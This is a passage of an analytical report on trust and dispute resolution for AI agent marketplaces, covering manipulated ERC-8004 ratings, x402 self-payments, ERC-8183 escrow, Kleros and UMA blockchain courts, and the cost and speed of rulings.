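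Finally, changing a score should cost more than anyone can gain by it. The median cost of raising an agent's score above 90 was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times that cost. That median covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, and past income is a rough guide to what an agent could steal next. Even so, a cost of 0.27 cents will not deter a seller that can gain $12 by disappearing with one payment.

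### What a shared funder proves

The proportions of reviewers that the study flagged as Sybils depend on a less certain method. A new blockchain address usually needs a little money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address back to the address that first funded it, then grouped reviewers with the same source.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that companies holding wallets for other people's agents often fund them all from one account, so a thousand unrelated customers can look like one person with a thousand wallets. They conclude that common funding alone never establishes that one party controls the wallets.

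In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour strengthens the evidence of coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then made no more transactions. The funding method excludes wallets first funded through a smart contract, as these were, so its count of Sybils may have missed one of the clearest examples. The method can also flag innocent reviewers.

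Coordinated reviews can also lower an agent's score. Twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings on BSC, nearly three-quarters of that chain's total, and most of the scores were 70. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median score rose by 9.1 points among BSC agents that still had ratings. This looks more like an automated assessor, or an attempt to lower other agents' scores, than sellers praising themselves. On Ethereum, the same step lowered the median by 11 points, and by 15.9 for agents that offered a service, as one would expect if sellers were inflating their own scores. In either case, a buyer will trust the ratings too much if it mistakes one operator's opinion for the opinions of twenty customers.

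A second study, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that more active agents tended to have better reputations after adjustment. This may be because good agents attract more business, but anyone willing to pay could also manufacture both the activity and the ratings.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves filtering to other services, which is a fair defense of the standard. Xiong and colleagues answer that the systems needed to judge reviewers do not yet exist, and that any such system would have to start from the same unreliable records. Their findings are strong evidence against using the raw average, but weaker evidence against counting only reviewers a buyer already has reason to trust. The study does not show that manipulated scores have cost anyone money.

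### Payments that return to the payer

Ling and colleagues found that many x402 payments never reach an outside seller, so requiring proof of payment may not exclude invented reviews. Base recorded 136.7 million x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each.

The researchers traced payments between addresses and sorted them into three groups. In 21.2% of payments, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated only within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a set of linked addresses, which could be one operator paying itself or a wallet company moving money among its customers. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify.

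The closed payments alone accounted for 54% of the money, leaving at most $20.3 million that might reflect real demand. Only $187,861 could be traced to a named service. Real demand lies somewhere between those figures, but the range is too wide to say how large the market is. Supply does look small. A Coinbase catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they led to 811 recipients, of which 249 had earned $10 or more.

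These payments are cheap to fake because facilitators cover the transaction fees, which came to about a quarter of a cent per payment. A seller could pay itself $20, rate itself, and reuse the $20 for the next review. The 27 perfect ratings in the earlier example would still cost the seller less than 15 cents. The few records that claimed proof of payment support this concern. The Sybil method flagged 92.6% of those on Base, the same proportion as for records with no evidence.

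### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define a test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
2. Fix the unit and range for each label.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed average, and limit how much each reviewer counts.
4. Tie each rating to a payment or task that the registry can verify.
5. Make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows.
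6. Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The third change would stop a single extreme score from skewing the result, but when scores are limited to a fixed range, a median can be easier to manipulate than an average. The seller with nine ratings around 60 needs ten perfect scores to raise its median to 100, but 27 to raise its average even to 90. Limiting each reviewer to one rating helps little if the seller can create ten reviewers for a few cents.

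The fourth change would be more effective if each payment carried an unavoidable charge. If an escrow kept 5% of every completed sale, faking 27 sales of $20 would cost $27, over twice what the seller could gain from one theft. A seller planning several thefts might still find that worthwhile. The sixth change would make new reviewers less useful to a cheat, but grouping them by funder would also count all the customers of one wallet company as one reviewer. Verified identities avoid that problem but reduce privacy.

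The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and revised the paper in response to the team's comments. They do not report that the team agreed to change the standard, and they have not built or tested their own proposals. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the registry as setting no limit on how much money a buyer could lose by trusting a score.

### Escrow with a single judge

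Escrow protects a buyer even if the seller's ratings are worthless. The best-documented example for AI agents is the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the Virtuals project. People use it on Base, where 668 of the 669 feedback records that carried an x402 payment code led to this escrow.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard version of this arrangement. It follows the usual escrow steps, except that the buyer names one evaluator at the start, and only that evaluator can approve or reject the finished work. If the evaluator does neither by the buyer's deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

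The proposal specifies "No dispute resolution or arbitration", so a rejection or an expired deadline is final. The evaluator is in effect an arbitrator that rules on every job, not only the contested ones.

The buyer can name itself as evaluator, which restores its incentive to keep a good file and withhold payment. An independent evaluator removes that incentive, but the outcome still favours the buyer if the evaluator doesn't respond. The seller spends $12 on each file, so it loses money once more than 40% of its good files go unpaid because an evaluator was careless, dishonest or offline. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) finds no time-limited alternative in Virtuals' own protocol if the evaluator withholds approval.

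The sample code published with ERC-8183 biases evaluators in the opposite direction, toward approval. If the platform sets an evaluator fee, the contract pays it only when the evaluator approves the work. This gives the evaluator a reason to approve poor work even if nobody bribes it. Paying the fee whatever the verdict would remove this incentive.

The sample code also omits a protection that the written proposal requires. The proposal has the buyer state the price it expects when it pays, so that the contract can refuse the payment if the seller has just changed the price. Without this check, a seller could raise the price from $20 to $50 just before the buyer pays, and the contract would take $50 if the buyer had authorised it to withdraw that much.

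A buyer can attach a "hook" to a job, an optional program that runs before and after each step and can block any step except the refund after the deadline. A dishonest buyer could therefore use a hook to stop the evaluator from approving the work, wait for the deadline and take its money back. A seller can protect itself by refusing jobs with unfamiliar hooks, and the sample code accepts only hooks that the platform has approved.

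### Verdicts that remain uncounted

ERC-8183 appears to be at an early stage. In a developers' forum thread titled *ERC-8183*, one participant welcomed what they called the first "production" deployment they knew of. A team in the same thread was still running its evaluators on a test network before a security audit. It had replaced its percentage fee with a fixed one for small jobs, presumably because a percentage of a few dollars would not cover the cost of an evaluation.

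One developer in the same *ERC-8183* thread described a test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek judged a piece of work. Two models approved it and one rejected it for lack of evidence. The job failed because the system required more agreement than that, and under the standard's rules the buyer would get a refund. In another *ERC-8183* post, a participant proposed choosing evaluators at random and making them post a stake, which would at least prevent a buyer from picking its own judge.

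These are developers' accounts of their own systems, and they include no rate of disputes or errors. Xiong and colleagues followed payments into the Virtuals escrow but do not report how many jobs ended in payment and how many in a refund. They found that the owners of 8.5% of registered agents on Base had replied to feedback, compared with almost none on the other two chains. Those replies could be thanks, automatic messages or answers to complaints, so they are a poor measure of how many disputes occurred.

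ERC-8183 recommends that contracts publish a notice whenever a job starts, succeeds, fails or expires, which would make jobs and their outcomes easy to count. The opening notice names both the buyer and the evaluator, so researchers could also see how often the buyer openly judged its own purchase, though not how often it did so through a second wallet. Checking whether the verdicts were right would be harder. A 99% approval rate could mean that sellers do good work or that evaluators approve everything, and the blockchain may hold only a hash of the work. Researchers would need the files, the terms the parties agreed to, and an independent reviewer to judge a sample of the work again.

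## The record of blockchain courts with human voters

Escrows for AI agents have produced few verdicts to study, but people have been deciding disputes on blockchains for years. Kleros has operated since 2019, and UMA's token holders have voted on thousands of contested questions. Both are private courts in which a program enforces the rulings and voters can stay anonymous. This makes them the closest thing to a field test of arbitration between agents that do not know each other.

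### From stake to appeal on Kleros

People who want to serve as Kleros jurors deposit its token, PNK, in a court for a particular kind of case. Suppose the buyer and seller of the address file named Kleros in their escrow contract. Under the rules described by Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023), in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, and by Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, their dispute would go as follows:

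1. **Filing.** The buyer rejects the file and pays a fee. The seller must also pay, and loses automatically if it doesn't respond in time.
2. **Draw.** A program picks jurors at random, say three. A juror's chance is proportional to their stake, and one person can be drawn twice and cast two votes.
3. **Vote.** The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. The option with the most votes wins.
4. **Appeal.** The loser can pay for a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, which means seven and then fifteen.
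5. **Settlement.** Once the appeals end, the escrow pays the winner, who also gets the fee back. Jurors who voted for the winning side share the loser's fee and take some of the stake of those who did not.

By November 2020, Kleros had resolved almost 500 disputes. About 400 people had served as jurors and earned about $123,000 in fees. That is roughly $250 per dispute, more than ten times the price of the address file. Fees vary by court. A Kleros guide explains that moderating a social media post should cost less than checking a program for bugs.

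The caseload has stayed small. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman report more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023, about one a day since the launch. Later totals are hard to find. Kleros (2025) celebrated the hundredth case on the test version of its new court that September. The disputes concern escrow payments, insurance claims, grants and, often, curated lists. A list might contain tokens that meet certain standards, and jurors decide whether a challenged entry belongs on it. Kyriakides and colleagues say rulings typically take days or weeks.

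Kleros appears to have enough willing jurors, but they may be staking more for the reward than out of interest in judging. *KIP-66*, a Kleros programme that rewards staking, reports that jurors had staked 35.7% of all PNK in October 2025, slightly above the target. Stakers were earning an estimated 26–28% a year in new tokens. Kyriakides and colleagues report that money is often the jurors' main motive and that those who can afford large stakes frequently dominate the pools.

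Nobody appears to have measured how often Kleros's jurors are wrong. Schwartzbach pointed out this gap in 2020, and the 2026 study by Kyriakides and colleagues gives neither an error rate nor the share of rulings overturned on appeal. An overturn rate would show only how often two panels disagreed, so a better test would be to have experts rejudge a sample of old cases. Kleros plans to archive the disputes from its test version, which could make this easier.

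### How often people challenge an answer on UMA

Polymarket settles its questions through UMA's version of optimistic settlement. Whoever proposes an answer typically posts a $750 bond, which a challenger must match, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a challenge period of two hours to two days, and another two to four days for a vote. UMA lets anyone who has staked its token vote, instead of drawing a jury, and weights each vote by the voter's stake.

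Challenges are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025, or 1%. On most of Polymarket's contracts, the first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second challenge sends the question to the voters.

Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes up to June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the question could be settled. The rest ended in "Yes" (25%), "No" (19%) or "unknown" (2%).

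A wrong answer stands if nobody challenges it, so a 1% dispute rate does not mean that 99% of answers are right. Wrong answers are unlikely to go unchallenged in a large market, since many traders would lose money and any one of them could object. In a small market, a trader with $20 at stake would need $750 to challenge an answer, even one that was clearly wrong.

### The vote on the mineral deal

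In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Another user challenged the proposal, and the question went to a vote. The voters chose "Yes", so the program paid the wrong side.

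Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, attributes the result to one actor with about 25% of the voting power. That isn't enough to win alone, because UMA requires 65%. But if that actor votes "Yes" and everyone else votes too, "Yes" needs only 53% of the remaining votes. Voters in the minority also lose part of their stake, so anyone who expects the large holder to win has a reason to vote the same way. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) describes how voters fear voting for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer, and cites Polymarket as an example.

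Liu and colleagues explain how a voter can profit from such a vote. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the false one cost almost nothing. A voter who buys them at 5 cents and then helps pass the false result receives $1 for each. An ordinary court would remove a juror who had bet on the case, but UMA can't do this if it doesn't know who its voters are.

Staked tokens are supposed to make it too expensive to take control of a UMA vote. Liu and colleagues compared the open bets in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the staked tokens. In 24 of the markets, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. This comparison overstates what one attacker could win, since nobody could buy every losing share. It also overstates what the attacker would lose, because UMA has no procedure for penalising a majority that votes falsely, so the attacker loses money only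 if the scandal lowers the price of the token.

### The argument over the suit

The market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025 raised a different problem. Ukraine's president had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion, but in late June he came to a NATO summit in the dark jacket, shirt and trousers described earlier. The market's rules left the answer to a consensus of credible reporting. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, while other people argued that it was not one in the usual sense. Users proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and in July the voters chose "No".

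Traders who had bet on "Yes" suspected large token holders of swaying the vote, as they had in March. But in March the voters had accepted a deal that did not exist, while this time everyone agreed on the facts and disagreed about the word "suit". Liu and colleagues treat the suit dispute as an example of a question that may have no single correct answer. Taking money from minority voters makes little sense in such a case, because they may have read the rules just as carefully as the majority.

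Some questions fail to cover the actual outcome because nobody foresaw it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could pay out on only one winner, but the championship ended with two.

A vote may not end the dispute either. Traders in another market bet on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by a deadline. It did, but announced the sale only after the deadline. The market resolved to "No", and by July 2026 traders had sued Polymarket over the result. A program can pay out on a ruling at once, but the loser can still go to court if there is a company to sue.

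### What UMA and Polymarket changed

Polymarket called the March vote "unprecedented" but let the result stand. Its newest contracts use a managed version of UMA's system, which can restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. By Nechepurenko's count, users disputed 0.3% of proposals under these contracts up to November 2025, compared with 2.6% under an older version. The rate may be lower because approved proposers are less likely to answer too early. But the newer contracts may also have carried easier questions, and Nechepurenko could not reconstruct who was allowed to propose at each date.

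The list restricts who can propose an answer, so it does not address the problem in March, when the false "Yes" won because of who could vote.

When the wording of a Polymarket question is unclear, its creator can publish a clarification on the blockchain. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications for 185,550 questions, most of them published before anyone had proposed an answer. Buyer and seller agents would need someone neutral to clarify their contracts, because whichever agent wrote the contract would clarify it in its own favour.

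### Courts that hardly anyone used

Aragon, which provides software for running organisations on Ethereum, had its own court that worked much like Kleros. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman report that Aragon's court had settled fewer than 50 disputes by 2023. A third service, Jur, had not settled any. Several others closed or never opened, including Aspera, which offered conciliation.

Aragon Court's problem seems to have been a lack of demand, since Kleros drew 1,500 cases with the same procedure. Aragon Court served organisations that used Aragon's software, whereas any application on Ethereum could send disputes to Kleros. Kyriakides and colleagues note that many people reach Kleros through another platform that has built it in. A court for AI agents would probably also need marketplaces or escrows to send it cases.

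### Accord's answer to the large voter

In October 2026, Schuh published Accord, a design for a court on the Solana blockchain. It keeps Kleros's random draw but gives each juror only one seat and one vote on a panel. Large token holders are more likely to be drawn, but their votes count no more than anyone else's. Successive appeals enlarge the panel from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and 31. Each kind of dispute has its own pool of jurors, and the token they stake can differ between pools, so an attacker who captures one pool does not control the others.

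A large holder can still split its stake among many identities to win several seats. The table shows how often it would then control a panel. The figures for 40% and 60% are Schuh's, and the first row applies the same formula to a holder like the one in March 2025.

| Attacker's share of the stake | Controls a panel of 3 | Controls a panel of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% |
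| 60% | 65% | 87% |

Accord therefore offers good protection against a holder with a quarter of the stake, as long as the victim keeps appealing, but appeals make things worse against a holder with most of the stake. Separate pools also make it cheaper to buy most of the stake in a pool, because each pool is smaller.

Schuh has tested the design only offline. In 200,000 simulated draws from a pool of 100 jurors, each juror was chosen at a rate within 14% of what the formula predicts. The simulation supports the arithmetic in the table, but it can't show whether jurors would judge well or resist bribes. Schuh acknowledges that a juror can prove to a briber how they voted by revealing the secret code that sealed the vote.

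Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which token holders would still vote but anyone could post a bond and take a suspect result to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the stake of those who had voted falsely and use it to compensate the victims. They estimate that, if checking a question costs a voter $1 on average, total rewards of $120 would attract enough votes in 99% of the markets that the available stake could secure. This estimate also comes from a simulation, and the proposal brings back the trusted authority that blockchain courts were meant to replace.

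### Public facts and delivered work

Polymarket's voters can look up whether two governments have signed a deal, but jurors in a dispute over an address file would need the file itself, and anonymous strangers should not see 10,000 names and addresses. Under Accord, an operator can encrypt the evidence separately for each juror, which hides it from the public but not from the operator or the jurors. Fewer people would also notice a false claim, because usually only the buyer has any reason to check the file, while thousands of traders may be watching a Polymarket question.

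These courts also rely on human voters and have handled few cases. eBay's 60 million disputes a year are more than 100,000 times Kleros's average yearly caseload up to 2023. Language models could vote much faster, and the best matched about 90% of UMA's results in the test described earlier. But a panel of models might follow a large token holder, as the human voters may have done in March 2025, particularly if the models' owners told them to maximise their income.

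Kleros's escrow cases are the closest match to disputes between agents, because the jurors decide whether someone did the work they were paid for. But the published totals combine these cases with challenges to lists and other disputes. It would help to know how many escrow cases there have been, how much money was at stake, and how often an expert who examined the work would have agreed with the jurors.

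## Whether dispute resolution can keep up with fast, numerous and small transactions

Kleros's early jurors earned about $250 per dispute, which might be reasonable for a large escrow but not for a $20 address file. Whether a sale is worth adjudicating depends on what a ruling costs, how long it takes, how many sales end in a dispute and how much money is at stake.

### The smallest sale worth a ruling

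Formal arbitration costs the most. In a mass arbitration, which groups many similar claims, deciding one case on documents alone cost at least $3,500 as of 2024, according to fees listed by JD Supra: $1,500 for the arbitrator, $1,400 for case management, $500 for the appointment and at least $100 for filing. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% when software prepares the case for a human arbitrator. Savings on that scale would still leave a bill of more than $1,900.

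The association's claims about speed don't quite agree. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association projects a small documents-only case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. On its own page, the association promises a time saving of only 20–25%, which would mean 45 to 60 days.

Jurors can be inexpensive. In Schuh's worked example for Accord, three jurors, paid $5 each, settle a $2,000 escrow in about four days. A platform could also pay an employee $30 an hour to spend ten minutes on each case, or $5 per case.

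A language model costs far less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that did well on the Polymarket disputes, went on sale in 2025 at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $15 per million written. A ruling that involved reading 10,000 tokens of evidence and writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 6 cents. Newer models have different prices, but even at ten times these prices the same ruling would cost only 60 cents.

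Transferring the money adds a small further cost. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the fee rate on the Base blockchain's test network. At that rate, their figures imply that settling an undisputed claim on Base would cost about 6 cents, although they put it below one cent. They also give an estimate of $278, which assumes a fee rate about 4,500 times the measured one.

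The table gives two minimums. The first is for a claimant who pays for the ruling, doesn't get the fee back and has a 90% chance of winning. The second is for a platform that spreads the cost over all its sales, assuming that 1% of sales end in a dispute and traders will accept a 3% charge. Card networks already charge about 3% plus 30 cents, according to *Bajillion* (2026), a design for very small payments.

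| Who decides | Cost of a ruling | Time | Smallest claim if the claimant pays | Smallest average sale if all sales share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator, documents only | $3,500 | 60–75 days | $3,889 | $1,167 |
| Kleros jurors, early average | $250 | Days or weeks | $278 | $83 |
| Three Accord jurors | $15 | About four days | $17 | $5 |
| Platform employee | $5 | Ten minutes plus the queue | $5.56 | $1.67 |
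| Language model, paid out on Base | $0.12 | Minutes | $0.13 | $0.04 |

The second minimum depends heavily on the dispute rate, which nobody knows for AI agents. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for agents' payments, therefore tests rates of defective work from 0.5% to 20%. If 20% of sales led to disputes, the average sale would have to be at least 80 cents for even the language model to be affordable. The average x402 payment on Base is 32 cents, but averages vary widely between facilitators. According to Ling and colleagues, payments through Heurist averaged 0.4 cents, while those through Meridian averaged $26.

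Software can handle large numbers of disputes more easily than people can. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports a peak of about 3.5 million x402 transactions a day in late 2025. If 1% of them led to disputes, a platform would need about 730 employees working eight-hour days, or a language model costing $4,200 a day, to resolve the 35,000 daily disputes. eBay's system handled more than four times as many.

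Bajillion targets payments as small as a millionth of a dollar, and no judge is cheap enough to rule on one that small. An agent would have to combine more than 130,000 of them into one claim to justify paying 12 cents for a ruling. A seller could exploit this by cheating a little at a time. If it failed to deliver on 10% of a million such payments, it would gain 10 cents, which is less than the ruling would cost.

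### Checking a few sales at random

A platform can also deter cheating by checking a sample of sales without waiting for complaints. Suppose it checks 1% of address files and catches every cheat it checks. A seller that gains $12 by cheating must then lose at least $1,200 when caught. The $20 still in escrow counts towards that, so the bond has to cover the other $1,180. With a bond of B dollars, the platform has to check at least 12/(20 + B) of the files.

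| Bond | Files checked | Cost per file sold, at $2 a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $1.20 |
| $20 | 30% | $0.60 |
| $100 | 10% | $0.20 |
| $1,180 | 1% | $0.02 |

A market therefore can't combine rare checks, small bonds and sellers that nobody can trace. Open entry is still possible if someone pays for more checks at the start. A newcomer could trade with 60% of its files checked and save its profits towards a bond. At $8 a file, it would need 148 sales to reach $1,180. An agent that sells a file every minute could do that in two and a half hours.

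Large penalties are hard on honest sellers when the check makes mistakes. The earlier test of 100 records wrongly fails about one in seven barely adequate files, so a $12 fine for each failure cost honest sellers $1.70 per file on average. If the platform tests only 1% of files instead of all of them, the fine has to be about $1,200 to deter cheating equally well. An honest seller's average cost is the same, but the seller now loses $1,200 at once about every 700 files, which could ruin a small business.

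Slow checks also require larger bonds. If the platform pays on delivery and needs a day to get its results, a seller can deliver 1,440 worthless files before the first result arrives. It earns $17,280 more than it would from honest work and is almost certain to be caught, so the bond must be at least that large. If results take an hour, the seller can cheat on 60 files and has a 45% chance of being caught, so a bond of about $1,590 is enough.

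### How stock exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges have long dealt with mistakes made at machine speed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some for a cent a share. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. if the price was at least 60% away from the last one before 2:40.

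They chose the 60% threshold after the event, so traders who bought during the panic couldn't have known which purchases would stand. Anyone who had already resold the shares at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but remain bound by the sale.

In September 2010 regulators approved thresholds for cancelling trades, which traders could know in advance. When an event affected 20 or more stocks, an exchange could cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For a single stock, the threshold was between 3% and 10%, depending on the stock's price. A trader normally had 30 minutes to request a review, and officials usually decided within another 30. In ordinary cases, the loser could appeal to a panel, whose decision was the exchange's final ruling.

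Faulty software at the broker Knight Capital tested these rules on 1 August 2012, when it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The trades involved 154 stocks, but prices had moved far enough for cancellation in only six. Knight lost more than $460 million. The rule depended only on price, so officials didn't have to investigate what had gone wrong, and most of the loss stayed with the firm whose software had failed.

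A market for agents could adopt a similar rule and cancel, for example, any file-cleaning job priced at more than five times the recent median. The agents' contracts would have to allow this, since the exchange in *Quoine v B2C2* lost because it had no right to cancel. But the rule wouldn't help a buyer who paid a normal price for a bad file. It would also be harder to enforce than on a stock exchange, because an x402 payment goes straight to the seller. US share trades took three business days to settle in 2010, so exchanges could cancel them before the money moved.

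### Card chargebacks

Card networks can reverse payments that have already reached the seller. A cardholder usually has up to 120 days to dispute a charge for specified reasons, such as non-delivery. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, and the seller can accept the loss or send evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network makes the final decision and charges the loser several hundred dollars. Because of that fee, neither bank has reason to take a $20 dispute to the network.

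Card chargebacks operate on a large scale, with roughly 260 million worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Datos Insights for Mastercard. A chargeback can recover money from a seller that has disappeared because the seller's bank is liable in its place, but an anonymous agent has no bank to take on that liability.

Buyers can also abuse chargebacks by falsely claiming that they didn't receive what they ordered. The payment company Stripe charges US sellers $15 for each dispute. If a false chargeback succeeded, a seller that had spent $12 cleaning a file would lose $27, which is more than its profit on three honest sales. Filing a false claim takes a person some effort, but a dishonest agent could file one after every purchase.

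Cards are unsuitable for the smallest payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a fixed fee of 30 cents uses up nearly all of a 31-cent payment.

### When the ruling comes too late

Even a correct ruling may recover little of the loss if other agents have already acted on the disputed work. Suppose the buyer mails a letter to all 10,000 addresses as soon as the file arrives, at 50 cents each. If the file is worthless, the buyer has wasted $5,000, and a $20 refund recovers 0.4% of that. The buyer may also have sold the file to other agents that are now sending their own letters.

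In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend naming arbitrators and cancellation periods in advance for agents that work across organisations. But they warn that parties can unwind a bad agreement "only at human speed". To trace the damage, they suggest tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag as agents pass the data on. Later buyers could then learn that a file was in dispute, but tagging wouldn't recall letters already sent.

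It is better to stop an action before it takes effect than to dispute it afterwards. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. A second check just before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would let the company cancel.

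*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through such a delay for a $50,000 trade on a blockchain. The trade can't take effect until 64 blocks after the agent submits it, and the owner's order to revoke the agent's authority needs about 20 blocks to become final. The owner sends the order after five blocks, so it becomes final at block 25 and the trade fails. On Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds, the owner would have less than nine minutes to notice the problem and respond. A longer delay gives people more time, but if five agents in a chain each wait 24 hours, the last one finishes five days late.

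### Holds and refund windows

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a more detailed timetable for purchases that a buyer may cancel. They work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version, and they have not yet measured it in use. Their design sets three deadlines. For an airline ticket, these would be:

1. The last moment at which the seller may issue the ticket against this payment.
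2. The moment at which the buyer can take unclaimed money back from escrow.
3. The moment at which the airline releases the reserved seat.

The first deadline falls just under five minutes before the second, which gives the seller's claim time to reach the blockchain and become final. Without that gap, the airline could issue a ticket just as the buyer withdrew the money. If the claim still arrives late, the operator has to pay the seller.

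When the escrow pays and how long the buyer has to object depend on how easily someone can check that the seller did its part. For physical orders, the escrow pays once the seller's system confirms shipment, and the buyer then has, for example, 24 hours to challenge the payment. If the only evidence is the seller's word, the buyer has about 72 hours. For freelance work, the closest match to the address file, the escrow pays only when the buyer accepts the work or an arbitrator rules. This protects the buyer but again gives it a reason to keep a good file while withholding approval.

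Cancellations and returns have a longer window, at least 30 days by default. Refunds come first from the seller's account, then from a reserve withheld from its sales, then from payments not yet released, and finally from the operator's own fund. An agent that sold a $20 file every minute would have $864,000 in refundable sales after 30 days, so the operator limits how much each seller can owe.

Requests that arrive too quickly could also exceed that limit. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller that has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit and receives a hundred requests for $1,000 quotes at once. If the system checks each request separately, all of them pass and the total could reach $190,000. They propose reserving part of the limit as soon as the operator issues a quote.

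### Undoing what an agent did

Some damage can be reversed. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Recourse for agents that change other organisations' databases and files. Before an agent acts, its operator posts a bond and registers what the agent may change, how to restore it and how much to pay for any remaining loss. If the agent deletes too many records, the system restores what it can from a saved copy and then pays for the rest. Data leaks and irreversible payments are outside the scheme because restoring a backup can't undo them.

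In a simulation with a database, local recovery alone left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, while Recourse left 2,470. More than half of that improvement came from blocking risky actions, and only 1,198 units came from compensation. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule did equally well, though a blockchain would prevent the company from refusing to pay.

In the simulation, a bond worth ten maximum payouts covered eight simultaneous agent failures in full but not sixteen. A fault in a widely used model could easily affect more agents than that at once.

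### Sending only the hard cases to people

eBay's staged process suggests a way to keep costs down, with software settling most disputes and people handling the rest. Suppose programs settle 9,000 of 10,000 disputes at almost no cost. A language model hears the other 1,000, Accord's jurors hear 100 of those on appeal, and an arbitrator hears the last ten. At the earlier prices, the model costs $120, the jurors $1,500 and the arbitrator $35,000. About 96% of the money goes on one dispute in a thousand, so the cost of the whole system depends mainly on how many cases reach the top.

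Designs differ in how they choose those cases. Stone's protocol sorts deals into classes in advance, while Mohammadkhani and colleagues sort them by type of goods. Recourse sorts claims by the quality of the evidence. If the company that runs the database has signed the records of what happened, a claim stands unless someone challenges it. Claims with weaker evidence go to arbitrators. In tests with ten kinds of fault, every claim went where the designers intended, but the designers had written both the rules and the expected answers.

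Appeals are another way to find the hard cases, provided that the losers who appeal mostly have good reason to. Suppose the model gets 15% of cases wrong and an employee, whose review costs $5, would get 5% wrong. Reviewing every $20 dispute would prevent errors worth $2 per case on average, less than the review costs. But if only appealed verdicts are reviewed and half of them are wrong, each review prevents errors worth $9 on average. If agents automatically appealed every loss, the share of appealed verdicts that are wrong would fall back to 15%, and review would no longer be worth its cost.

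Public institutions may already be seeing something similar. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT appeared. In most of the cases, people used language models to write the text and submitted it themselves, so fully automated filing could cause larger surges.

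The first stage of review may handle most of the volume. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts, finds that judges dismiss complaints flagged as AI-written more often and earlier than others. A program could reject many weak claims cheaply, but long submissions are harder to handle. Some filings in the German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. At about 500 tokens a page, having a model read one would cost $6, a hundred times the cost of the ruling priced earlier. A platform could cap the length of submissions or charge by the page.

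A fee can discourage baseless appeals without blocking good ones. Suppose an appeal over $20 costs $5, refunded if the appeal succeeds. A party with a 5% chance of success loses $3.75 on average by appealing, while one with a 95% chance gains $18.75. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees for public services fall hardest on poorer people, and an agent with an empty account would face the same barrier. Limiting the number of claims per agent avoids that problem but requires a reliable way to identify agents, since one that has reached its limit could otherwise continue under a new name for a few cents.

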